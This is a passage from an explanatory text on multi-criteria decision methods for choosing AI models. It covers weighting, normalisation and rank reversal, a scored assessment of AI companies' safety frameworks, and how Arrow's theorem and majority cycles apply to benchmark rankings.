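The pharmacist's weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for consistency apply to scales from 0 to 100. If the hospital had instead set each scale to run from the worse model's score to the better model's, accuracy would run from 90% to 94% and consistency from 80% to 92%. The accuracy scale would then span 4 points, worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to her, and the consistency scale 12 points, worth 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Dividing each value by their sum would lower the weight of accuracy from 0.8 to 0.57 and raise the weight of consistency from 0.2 to 0.43, even though her preferences haven't changed and she would still pick Model A.

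An accuracy weight of 0.8 doesn't indicate anyone's preferences unless the range of each scale is known. If scale *i* is cut down to a range of *r<sub>i</sub>* points, its new weight is *w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub>*. If all the candidates were equally accurate, the accuracy scale would have a range of zero and therefore a weight of zero, however much everyone cares about accuracy.

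This is a good reason to find out what the candidates can do before asking anyone for weights. Bergup and colleagues first interviewed 16 stakeholders about their objectives, then generated energy systems that covered a wide range on each measure, and only then asked about preferences. Twelve people took part in this second round, and two of them answered jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. None came from a utility company, because the two utility representatives who had helped define the objectives did not return.

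Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, propose a similar order for a hypothetical lender. The lender's model predicts how likely applicants are to repay, and the lender has to choose the probability above which it approves a loan, with one threshold for applicants under 26 and another for older ones. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of thresholds and applied a minimum requirement, discarding about half because one group's approval rate was less than 80% of the other's. They then plotted profit against two measures of fairness for the remaining pairs. A policy-maker can use these plots to see how much profit a gain in fairness would cost before saying how much each should count.

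### Asking people for weights

The quickest method is direct rating. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the stakeholder gives the least important criterion a 1 and rates each of the others by how many times more important it is. The doctor might give simplicity 1, consistency 2 and accuracy 7. Dividing each rating by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The method takes a minute, but Zhang and colleagues cite research by Bottomley and Doyle which found that people who repeat the exercise often give different weights. A more basic objection is that the stakeholder rates the criteria without being given a range for each, so it's unclear what the doctor means when she says that accuracy is seven times as important as simplicity.

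Swing weighting takes into account the range of the candidates' scores on each criterion. The doctor imagines a model with the worst score on every criterion: 60 for accuracy, 50 for consistency and 40 for simplicity. She then picks the criterion she would most like to raise to the best score among the candidates. Her choice is accuracy, so the swing from 60 to 90 gets 100 points. She rates the other swings relative to that one, giving 30 points to raising consistency from 50 to 80 and 25 to raising simplicity from 40 to 95. Dividing each rating by the total of 155 gives weights of 0.65 for accuracy, 0.19 for consistency and 0.16 for simplicity.

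These weights apply to scales that run from the worst candidate to the best. If she meant her direct ratings for scales from 0 to 100, they convert to 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17, so her two sets of answers agree well. The swing weights also imply that she would give up about seven points of simplicity for one point of accuracy. An analyst can tell her this, and if she finds it absurd, she should revise her answers.

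In swing weighting, people have to compare models that don't exist, which they find hard. They also tend to adjust a criterion's weight too little when its range changes, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in experiments published in 1993. With both swing weighting and direct rating, if an analyst splits accuracy into accuracy for adults and accuracy for children, people usually give the two parts more total weight than they gave the whole. Whoever draws up the list of criteria can therefore influence the weights without meaning to.

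The analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, asks for comparisons between pairs. Thomas Saaty, a mathematician, developed it in the 1970s. For each pair of criteria, the stakeholder says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the doctor rates accuracy 4 against consistency and 6 against simplicity, and rates consistency 2 against simplicity. These answers and their reciprocals fill a matrix:

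| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Consistency | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Her answers contradict each other slightly. If accuracy counts four times as much as consistency, and consistency twice as much as simplicity, then accuracy should count eight times as much as simplicity, but she said six. AHP finds a compromise by solving *Mw* = *λw*, where *M* is the matrix and *λ* is its largest eigenvalue. The solution *w* is the principal eigenvector, and scaling its entries to add up to 1 gives the weights. The doctor's weights are 0.70 for accuracy, 0.19 for consistency and 0.11 for simplicity.

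The eigenvalue also measures how consistent the answers are. With *n* criteria, *λ* equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is (*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. Here *λ* is 3.009, so the index is 0.005 and the ratio is 0.008. Saaty suggested accepting ratios of up to 0.1. If the doctor had rated accuracy only 2 against simplicity, the ratio would have been 0.19 and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider her answers.

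Zhang and colleagues choose AHP because they expect it to produce more consistent and reliable weights than direct rating. The consistency ratio catches careless answers, but it only measures whether answers given in one sitting agree with one another. The doctor might give a different but equally consistent set next month. AHP also has the same main fault as direct rating, because people judge how much more important one criterion is than another without being given a range.

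The scale can also make a careful person look careless. Suppose the auditor thinks simplicity is five times as important as consistency, and consistency five times as important as accuracy. She should then rate simplicity 25 against accuracy, but the scale stops at 9. If she answers 9, her consistency ratio is just over 0.1, so she fails the test only because the scale is too short.

### Rescaling can change the winner

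AHP is also used to score the candidates, and in its original form it divides each score on a criterion by the sum of all the candidates' scores on it. This is one of several kinds of normalisation, which puts measures with different units on a common scale. Normalisation looks like a technicality, but it changes the range of each scale. If the weights stay the same, it can change the winner. With the hospital's average weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, four common choices give these totals:

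| Normalisation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores out of 100) | 63 | 70 | 70.5 | C |
| Divide by the sum of the scores | 0.304 | 0.346 | 0.350 | C |
| Divide by the best score | 0.714 | 0.801 | 0.792 | B |
| Min-max: worst score becomes 0, best becomes 1 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.400 | B |

C loses under min-max normalisation because its main strength is simplicity, where the scores are furthest apart. The candidates' scores span 55 points on simplicity but only 30 on each of the other criteria. Min-max rescales all three spans to the same range, so a point of simplicity counts for less relative to a point of accuracy than it did before. Converting the weights along with the scores, to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, prevents this, and C then wins under min-max too, by 0.520 to 0.507.

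Normalisation can also make the choice between two candidates depend on a third. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital Model D, which scores 30 for accuracy, 20 for consistency and 40 for simplicity. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the range of accuracy and consistency scores. Under min-max normalisation with the original weights, B drops from first place to second with 0.676, and C wins with 0.700.

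More strangely, dividing by the sum can make a model lose its lead when an exact copy of it is added. If another supplier offers a copy of C, B's total becomes 0.258 and C's 0.256. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described this kind of rank reversal in AHP in 1983. Defenders of AHP replied that it can be reasonable, since a product may be worth less once it is no longer unique. That makes sense for a painting, but a copy of C doesn't make C any worse at summarising records. Later versions of AHP also let users divide by the best score. A copy can't change the other models' scores under that method, but a new candidate that raises the best score still can.

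The safest remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before anyone sees the candidates, for instance at the worst acceptable and the best plausible performance. This is harder when there are thousands of candidates. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends models from a collection of 71,274 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The tool applies min-max normalisation to measures such as model size and number of downloads. If the most popular candidate has 10 million downloads and the least popular has almost none, a model with 100,000 scores about 0.01 and one with 10,000 scores about 0.001. These scores are almost the same, but they might be far apart if the most popular candidate were removed.

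### Sixty-five weights in one score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used weighted scoring to assess twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had earlier adapted most of the 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve got on each criterion would get 54%.

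Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (the highest possible standard). Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, because the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. To limit this problem, two researchers reviewed all the scores given by others, and the report includes the reasons for each score.

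The weights are nested. Each of the four groups counts for 25% of the total and contains subgroups and criteria with their own weights. Covering the main risks known from the literature counts for 50% of a subgroup that counts for 40% of risk identification, so its share of the total is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. A commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report counts for 15% of 10% of 50% of 25%, or about 0.19%. Stelling and colleagues list the lack of this commitment as a gap at all twelve companies, but closing it completely would raise a company's total score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

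Nesting also makes a criterion's weight depend on how many others share its group. Risk identification has 9 criteria and risk treatment has 21, but each group counts for 25% of the total, so an average criterion counts for 2.8% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. The researchers may have intended this, but it is hard to tell from the nested percentages. Showing each of the 65 criteria as a percentage of the total would let readers judge.

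In a few places the assessment uses a rule other than addition. A company can support its claim to have adequate security by describing its measures and showing that they work, or by having outsiders verify them. The score is the higher of the weighted average for the first approach and the score for outside verification. Anthropic's average was 40%, so its 25% for outside verification added nothing. How much verification adds therefore depends on how much evidence the company already offers, and a plain sum can't represent that dependence.

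The total also covers only what companies promise in these documents, and they may do more or less. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The report discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

### Trying other weights

Because Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and scores, readers can see what happens when the weights change. The table gives the published group scores for the two leading companies, followed by the totals with equal weights and with a little more weight on identifying and analysing risks:

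| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total at 25% each | Total at 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 32.1 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

Changing each weight by a fifth is enough to put OpenAI first, and so is changing one disputed grade. If the reviewers had given Anthropic 25% instead of 50% for covering known risks, it would have lost 1.25 points, which is more than its lead. But no weights on the four groups could put any of the other ten companies first, because each scores below Anthropic on all four or below OpenAI on all four. The assessment therefore provides good evidence that these two policies scored highest by its criteria, but almost no evidence about which of the two is better.

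Joonbakhsh and colleagues designed HugSelect to run a test of this kind automatically. A user describes what they need, and a language model turns the request into weights by looking for phrases such as "must support" or "preferably". The tool then raises and lowers the weights by 20% to see whether its top recommendations change. This is a sensible precaution when the weights are guesses from a few words, but the paper reports no results from it. The closest evidence is an experiment on 44 cases from published research, which checked whether HugSelect's top ten included the model the researchers had used. It did in 61% of cases, and in 23% after the team removed all the criteria that describe what a model can do. This shows that those criteria matter, but removing them is a far larger change than adjusting weights by 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of small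 errors in the weights.

A criterion's weight doesn't affect the ranking when every model scores the same on that criterion. In the paper's main example, a team wants a model for answering clinical questions. The weights are 0.25 for the right task, 0.25 for a permissive licence, 0.20 for the right file format, and 0.15 each for user-reported efficiency and reliability. The first three criteria are pass-or-fail. If the team treats them as minimum requirements, every remaining model gets the same 0.70 from them, and the order depends only on efficiency and reliability. The team should then focus on the two smallest weights, because changing the licence's weight wouldn't affect the order.

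The same 20% test changes the winner for only one of the hospital's three stakeholders, the doctor. If she lowers her weight for accuracy from 0.7 to 0.56 and raises the other two in proportion, B overtakes A by 71.5 to 70.9. The records manager and the auditor can each raise or lower any one of their weights by 20%, adjusting the others in proportion, and keep their original winner. The doctor's choice changes at an accuracy weight of about 0.57, so before she argues for A, she should work out whether she would really give accuracy more than that.

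## Combining rankings, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

When the hospital chose a model to summarise patient records, the winner under weighted scoring changed with the weights and the normalisation method. One response is to discard the scores and keep only the models' ranking on each criterion. Stretching or shrinking a scale doesn't change the ranking, so nobody has to choose a normalisation method.

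Sometimes a ranking is all that people have. A nurse may know which of two models writes more clearly without being able to say by how much. Morreau (2013) notes in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that Kuhn thought the same was true of the historically important choices between theories. Morreau gives the example of Darwin's theory of evolution in 1859, which had a vague notion of fitness and no account of heredity, so nobody could have said exactly how well it fitted the data.

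The three models for summarising records rank as follows, with their scores in brackets:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A (90) | B (70) | C (60) |
| Consistency | B (80) | C (60) | A (50) |
| Simplicity | C (95) | B (60) | A (40) |

The simplest way to combine rankings is pairwise majority, which compares the models two at a time and picks the one that ranks higher on more criteria. B and C each beat A on consistency and simplicity, and B beats C on accuracy and consistency, so the overall ranking is B, C, A. Weighted scoring with the stakeholders' average weights put C first, but pairwise majority treats C's 35-point lead on simplicity the same as a one-point lead.

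### A majority cycle

Suppose the supplier simplifies Model A, which raises its simplicity score from 40 to 70 and leaves everything else unchanged. A now ranks second on simplicity, ahead of B, so it beats B on accuracy and simplicity. B still beats C, and C still beats A. Whichever model the hospital picks, another one is better on two of the three criteria, so no overall ranking agrees with all three results. The French mathematician Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, for voters in 1785.

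The Borda count, which dates from the same period, avoids cycles by averaging each candidate's ranks. In the cycle, every model has one first place, one second and one third, so all three tie with an average rank of 2. If another supplier enters Model D, which comes second on accuracy and last on the other two criteria, B and C each drop one place on accuracy. Their averages worsen to 2.33, and A wins. D has broken the tie between A and B without changing how they compare on any criterion.

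### Arrow's four conditions

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind affect every rule for combining rankings. His rules take in a profile, which is a list of rankings with one for each voter or, here, each criterion. They return one overall ranking, which has to compare every pair of candidates and contain no cycles. Ties are allowed. Arrow asked for four conditions:

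- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an overall ranking for every possible profile.
- Weak Pareto: a candidate that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two candidates depends only on their order on each criterion, and not on where any other candidate comes.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion on which a lead always guarantees a lead overall.

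No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of criteria greater than one. Pairwise majority fails because some profiles produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count violates independence. Ranking by accuracy and using the other criteria only to break ties meets the first three conditions, but it makes accuracy a dictator.

With two criteria, say accuracy and consistency, the proof takes only a few steps:

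1. Suppose A leads B on accuracy but trails it on consistency. The rule must place one of them at least level with the other. Say it places A at least level with B. (If it favours B instead, the same argument works with the two criteria swapped.)
2. Take a profile in which the order is A, B, C on accuracy and B, C, A on consistency. By independence, A is still at least level with B. B leads C on both criteria, so by weak Pareto it ranks above C overall. A must therefore rank above C.
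3. A leads C only on accuracy. By independence, A must rank above C in every profile where A leads on accuracy and C on consistency, wherever B comes.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the models in other positions shows that a lead on accuracy settles every pair. Accuracy is a dictator.

The proof shows how restrictive independence is. If the rule favours accuracy for one pair, it must do so for every pair, because it can't take into account how large the leads are.

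### Criteria as voters

Arrow wrote about people's preferences, but Okasha argued in 2011 that the theorem applies equally well to choosing between scientific theories, because each criterion ranks the theories as a voter ranks candidates. He finds all four conditions reasonable in science. A rule should work for any set of rankings. A theory that is better on every criterion should rank higher. How Ptolemy's system compares with Copernicus's shouldn't depend on the merits of a third theory. And no criterion should be a dictator, because if simplicity were one, scientists could never prefer a more complicated theory, however well it did on everything else.

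If he is right, no rule for theory choice that uses only rankings is acceptable, whereas Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules.

Okasha considers several ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. One is that the theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates. Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two, and majority rule then meets all the conditions. But scientists often choose among more than two. Climate researchers compare many models, and a correlation between *x* and *y* could mean that *x* causes *y*, that *y* causes *x*, or that something else causes both.

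A strict empiricist might accept accuracy as a dictator. Okasha's main objection is that data contain errors, so the theory that fits the data best may have fitted the errors too. Someone would also have to decide the order in which the other criteria break ties. Another option is to choose only the best candidate instead of ranking them all, but similar impossibility results apply if the choices have to be reasonably consistent with one another.

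### Rankings that cannot occur

Morreau rejects the condition of unrestricted domain because a rule doesn't need to handle rankings that can never occur. Some criteria are rigid, meaning they can order a given set of theories in only one way. For example, new data can't change which of two statistical models has fewer adjustable parameters. Fit to the data isn't rigid, but it can't produce every ranking either. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

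Morreau built a toy model of science to show how much difference this makes. Its theories are sets of possible worlds, and a theory fits the data better the closer its worlds are to those the data allow. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 of them can arise in the model.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that he overlooked this point but denies that it removes the threat. Mathematicians have proved versions of Arrow's theorem for many smaller domains, so Morreau would also have to show that an acceptable rule exists for the profiles that remain. John Weymark found such a rule for two criteria, one of them rigid, with no ties.

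A rule can meet Arrow's conditions and still be unacceptable. For example, a rule could always put the simplest theory first and rank the others by accuracy. This meets weak Pareto, because no theory can beat the simplest one on both criteria. It also meets independence, and neither criterion is a dictator. But no scientist would use it, since the simplest theory comes first however badly it fits the data. Weymark showed that every rule in this case has a similar fault. Any three theories include at least one pair whose order a single criterion always decides.

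Morreau also proves that an impossibility returns if the rule has to be neutral and the domain is what he calls rich. No rule can then meet both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. A neutral rule treats all pairs of candidates alike. If A beats B when A leads on accuracy and trails on simplicity, then C must beat D when C does the same. A domain is rich if every pattern of rankings for three candidates occurs somewhere in it, though not necessarily for the same three.

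He constructs a rich domain in the toy model from 12 theories and 52 sets of data, but leaves open whether real science has one. This may be the more important result for an organisation that buys many AI models. A model's parameter count is rigid, but counts differ between models, and neutrality is close to what people mean by judging every supplier by the same standards.

### More information than a ranking

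Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's result by using work by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that the result depends on how little information the rule receives. The rule needs scores instead of rankings, and also some comparison between criteria, such as how a gain on one compares with a loss on another. Scores alone are not enough. If each criterion has its own interval scale, an analyst may stretch the simplicity scale without changing the accuracy scale, and a rule that must give the same ranking before and after this change is still subject to the theorem.

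Weighted scoring escapes the theorem because the weights provide this comparison, but each stakeholder's weights provide a different one. Okasha recognises that escaping Arrow's problem this way leads back to Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules.

If every criterion has a ratio scale and no score is negative, percentage changes are enough to compare scores across criteria. If one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate, that is true in any units. The weighted geometric mean uses these percentage differences. Changing the units of one criterion multiplies every candidate's result by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Stakeholders can still disagree about the weights, which are the powers to which the scores are raised.

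Okasha's main example is Bayesian inference, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose the first theory has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, and the second has a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.3. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the second theory wins. If the second theory's likelihood were 0.15, its product would be 0.045 and the first theory would win. In both cases the first theory has the higher prior and the second has the higher likelihood, so a rule that used only these rankings would have to give the same result in both.

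Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, objects that scientists seldom have this much information. Scientists can count the parameters of a statistical model, but biologists in the 1940s who debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA had no parameters to count. Okasha accepts that fruitfulness probably allows only a ranking. Stegenga adds that the Bayesian example moves the problem to the prior probabilities. If simplicity and scope help determine a theory's prior probability, scientists need a rule for combining them, and the theorem threatens that rule too.

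Okasha replies that he never claimed the escape was always available, and that he was interested in conflicting criteria generally rather than in Kuhn's list. He and Stegenga therefore disagree little in principle, but Stegenga's point about priors still applies to anyone who starts from Kuhn's criteria.

Okasha's proposal to use more information than rankings suits AI models better than most scientific theories, because error counts, response times and costs all have ratio scales. Clarity and ease of inspection usually don't, so a hospital that cares about them has a mixture of scores and rankings. Grades can also add information if "Good" means the same on every criterion, and Majority Judgment uses them this way.

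*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017) argues that the threat from Arrow's theorem disappears if we take seriously what Kuhn wrote about subjective elements in theory choice. For Kuhn, these include how each scientist interprets an ambiguous criterion. Ambiguity alone can't remove the threat, because splitting "simplicity" into two precise criteria only adds another ranking, and the theorem holds for any finite number of rankings, as Stegenga notes. The individual has to contribute something that the shared rankings leave out. This may explain how one scientist can choose rationally, but it helps less when a pharmacist and a ward manager must make one recommendation together.

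### Cycles and reversals on a real benchmark

For several years, researchers have used voting theory to study AI benchmarks. Vote'n'Rank, a framework that Rofin and colleagues published in 2023, applies eight voting procedures to multi-task benchmarks. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to analyse such benchmarks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability.

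Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat metrics, instead of tasks, as the voters. A metric here is a measure that the benchmark reports, such as accuracy or running time. Their main data come from HELM MMLU, which tests 23 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on questions in 57 academic subjects. In formal logic they found this cycle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
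|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of answer in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so a majority vote across the three criteria produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

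Many benchmarks avoid cycles by using the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged across metrics. This is equivalent to the Borda count. If there are *k* models and no ties, a model in place *r* on a metric beats *k* − *r* of its *k* − 1 rivals, so its win rate on that metric is (*k* − *r*)/(*k* − 1). Averaging win rates therefore puts the models in the same order as averaging ranks.

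Like the Borda count, it can reverse the order of two models when another is added. In high school world history, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and came sixteenth overall. Because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on time but did not move GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects, though 15 models form 105 pairs that could reverse.

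### Single-peaked rankings

Morreau argued that some profiles can't occur. A more practical question for a benchmark designer is whether the profiles that do occur have a structure that prevents cycles. The best-known such structure is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if one can arrange the models along a line so that each metric has one best model and the others get steadily worse with distance from it on either side. Model size might provide such a line, with small models best on speed and larger ones best on accuracy.

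On questions about human aging, for example, three models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | **85.7%** | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | **1.000** |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2% | **0.380** | 1.013 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in the table's order. GPT-4-0613, in the middle, beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5-Turbo beats GPT-4-1106-Preview, also on two.

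The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle if the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd. If the best model on each metric is listed in order along the line, the middle entry is the winner. It beats any model to its left on every metric whose best model is the winner itself or lies further right, and those metrics are a majority. The same argument applies to models on its right.

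With three models and no ties, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. GPT-4-0613 never comes last here, but in the formal logic example each model comes last once. At the hospital, Model B never came last until the supplier simplified Model A.

Gordienko and colleagues test for two other structures. Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that, on each metric, one group ranks entirely above the other. They are distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. Group-separability prevents cycles when the number of metrics is odd, and distance restriction to degree 1 always prevents them.

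### Why the two counts differ

To find out how common cycles are, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of three to nine models, 42 sets of three to six metrics, and the 57 subjects into 198,702 profiles. Pairwise majority produced a ranking without cycles or other inconsistencies in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

This estimate is compatible with finding cycles in 51 of 57 subjects because the two figures measure different things. The count of 51 shows that almost every subject contains a cycle somewhere, while the sample estimates how often someone comparing a particular set of models would meet one. To get the count, the researchers searched each subject for a cycle among any three of 22 models on any three of six metrics. That gives 1,540 sets of models and 20 sets of metrics, or 30,800 combinations. If each combination had an independent one in 10,000 chance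 of producing a cycle, the search would still find one in about 95% of subjects. Real combinations overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

The search also included three metrics, such as perplexity, that the sample left out. The sample used two efficiency metrics, time and length, and four versions of accuracy that differ only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow. These versions rank models almost identically, and they outnumber the efficiency metrics in 32 of the 42 sets. In those sets they can usually outvote time and length together, so much of the 93.65% reflects agreement between nearly identical metrics.

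The results for sets of three metrics confirm this:

| Metrics | Profiles that are single-peaked | Profiles in which majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |
| Random rankings | 46.13% | About 82% |

The 80.84% should be compared with the 82% in the table rather than the 66.64% for random rankings, which also covers sets with four or six metrics, where ties often prevent a consistent ranking. With three metrics, random rankings give a consistent ranking about 94% of the time for three models and 68% for five, and weighting such figures by the sizes of the 83 model sets gives the 82%. The benchmark therefore produced consistent majorities about as often as chance would when it used one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. The metrics in these sets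 also differ most in what they measure, which is when people most need a rule for combining them.

### From a failed ranking to a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers turn each metric into a ranking for each task and test whether the rankings have one of the three structures. If every task passes, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking for each, and a method similar to taking a median combines these into one ranking for the whole benchmark. If a task has none of the structures, the designer proceeds as follows:

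1. Check the majority results directly. If they form a consistent ranking, report it.
2. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other model.
3. If there is no such model, find the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Report this group as a shortlist, together with the conflicting results inside it, and choose from it by what matters most in the application.

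Voting theorists call the group in the third step the Smith set. The researchers tried the procedure on HELM MMLU and on two collections of datasets for simpler machine-learning classifiers:

| Benchmark and metrics | Profiles | At least one structure | Consistent ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, time, length | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB: accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
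| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The structures guarantee a consistent ranking, but many profiles without them have one too, so failing the test is only weak evidence of inconsistency. On OpenML, only four of the 80 datasets had any of the structures, but 61 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the other 19, there was a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. A buyer who needs only one model is therefore more likely to get a clear answer than someone who wants a complete leaderboard.

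Small changes to the test can still alter the result. When the HELM MMLU questions were resampled, a model that had beaten all the others did so again in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

A consistent ranking can also be a poor guide to which model to use. On the questions about human aging, GPT-4-0613 ranks above GPT-4-1106-Preview because it is 0.07 seconds faster and its answers are 0.03 bytes shorter on average, even though it is 2.2 points less accurate. Many users would accept slightly slower, longer answers for that much more accuracy.

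The procedure allows for unequal weights by counting a metric's ranking more than once. Each weight is then a number of votes, whereas in weighted scoring it sets how much a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another, so the two methods can give very different results. The doctor's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give accuracy seven votes out of ten. Accuracy alone would then decide every comparison, and a model with a one-point lead in accuracy would win however badly it did on the other metrics.

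Under pairwise majority, adding or removing a model can also change the winner, even though it doesn't change how any two of the others compare. If the hospital could choose only between B and C, it would pick B. Once the simplified Model A is available, B still beats C, but A beats B and C beats A, so the shortlist contains all three. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate model on the shortlist if accuracy is the main objective. The hospital would then buy A, which the doctor had wanted from the start, and the auditor could fairly object that C is better than A on two of the three criteria.

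## Grading candidates instead of ranking them

Pairwise majority left the hospital with a cycle once the supplier had simplified Model A. The doctor, the records manager and the auditor could grade the models instead. Suppose they agree that, on every criterion, a score of 85 or more is Very Good, 70 to 84 is Good, 55 to 69 is Fair and anything lower is Poor:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity | Middle grade |
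|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very Good (90) | Poor (50) | Good (70) | Good |
| B | Good (70) | Good (80) | Fair (60) | Good |
| C | Fair (60) | Fair (60) | Very Good (95) | Fair |

If the middle grade counts as the overall grade, C comes last and the hospital needs only a tie-break between A and B.

A grade carries more information than a place in a ranking. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* gives the example of Michelin stars. A restaurant with three stars ranks above another whether the other has two stars or none, so the ranking alone doesn't show how many stars either has. A grade carries less information than a score because it covers a range of scores. For example, B's 70 for accuracy and 80 for consistency both become Good. Candidates also tie often when there are few grades, as with Michelin, which has four categories for tens of thousands of restaurants.

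Grades provide enough extra information to avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only rankings. Grades show whether one model leads another by one step or three. If Good means the same level on every criterion, a rule can also weigh a lead on simplicity against a deficit on accuracy. And because each model's overall grade depends only on its own grades, adding a third model can't reverse the order of the other two.

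### Adding up verdicts

Gaertner and Wüthrich proposed a rule of this kind for scientific theories in 2015. On each criterion, a scientist gives every theory one of five grades: very high, high, satisfactory, just sufficient or insufficient. The grades are worth from 5 points down to 1, and the theory with the highest total wins. To give a criterion more weight, the scientist splits it into two.

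The standard a theory must meet to earn a given verdict depends on the research project. High accuracy might mean a match to several decimal places in particle physics, and agreement with what people said in interviews in sociology. The standards can also differ between criteria, but a "sufficient" on one criterion must count the same as a "sufficient" on another. An "insufficient" doesn't eliminate a theory, because Gaertner and Wüthrich follow Kuhn in setting no minimum requirement on any single criterion.

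Their own example shows that the choice of scale can change the result. Two scientists, Anna and Peter, agree that Theory 1 is better on one criterion and Theory 2 is better on the other two. Both grade the worse theory "insufficient" (1 point) on each criterion. Peter's only other grade is "high" (2 points), so Theory 2 wins by 5 to 4. Anna's scale also includes "sufficient" (2 points), which makes "high" worth 3. She grades Theory 1 "high" on its better criterion but Theory 2 only "sufficient" on its two, so the theories tie at 5 each.

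Adding points also treats ordinal grades as an interval scale. In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) consider this rarely justified. They developed Majority Judgment for elections and juries, and this rule needs only the order of the grades.

### Majority Judgment and the two astronomies

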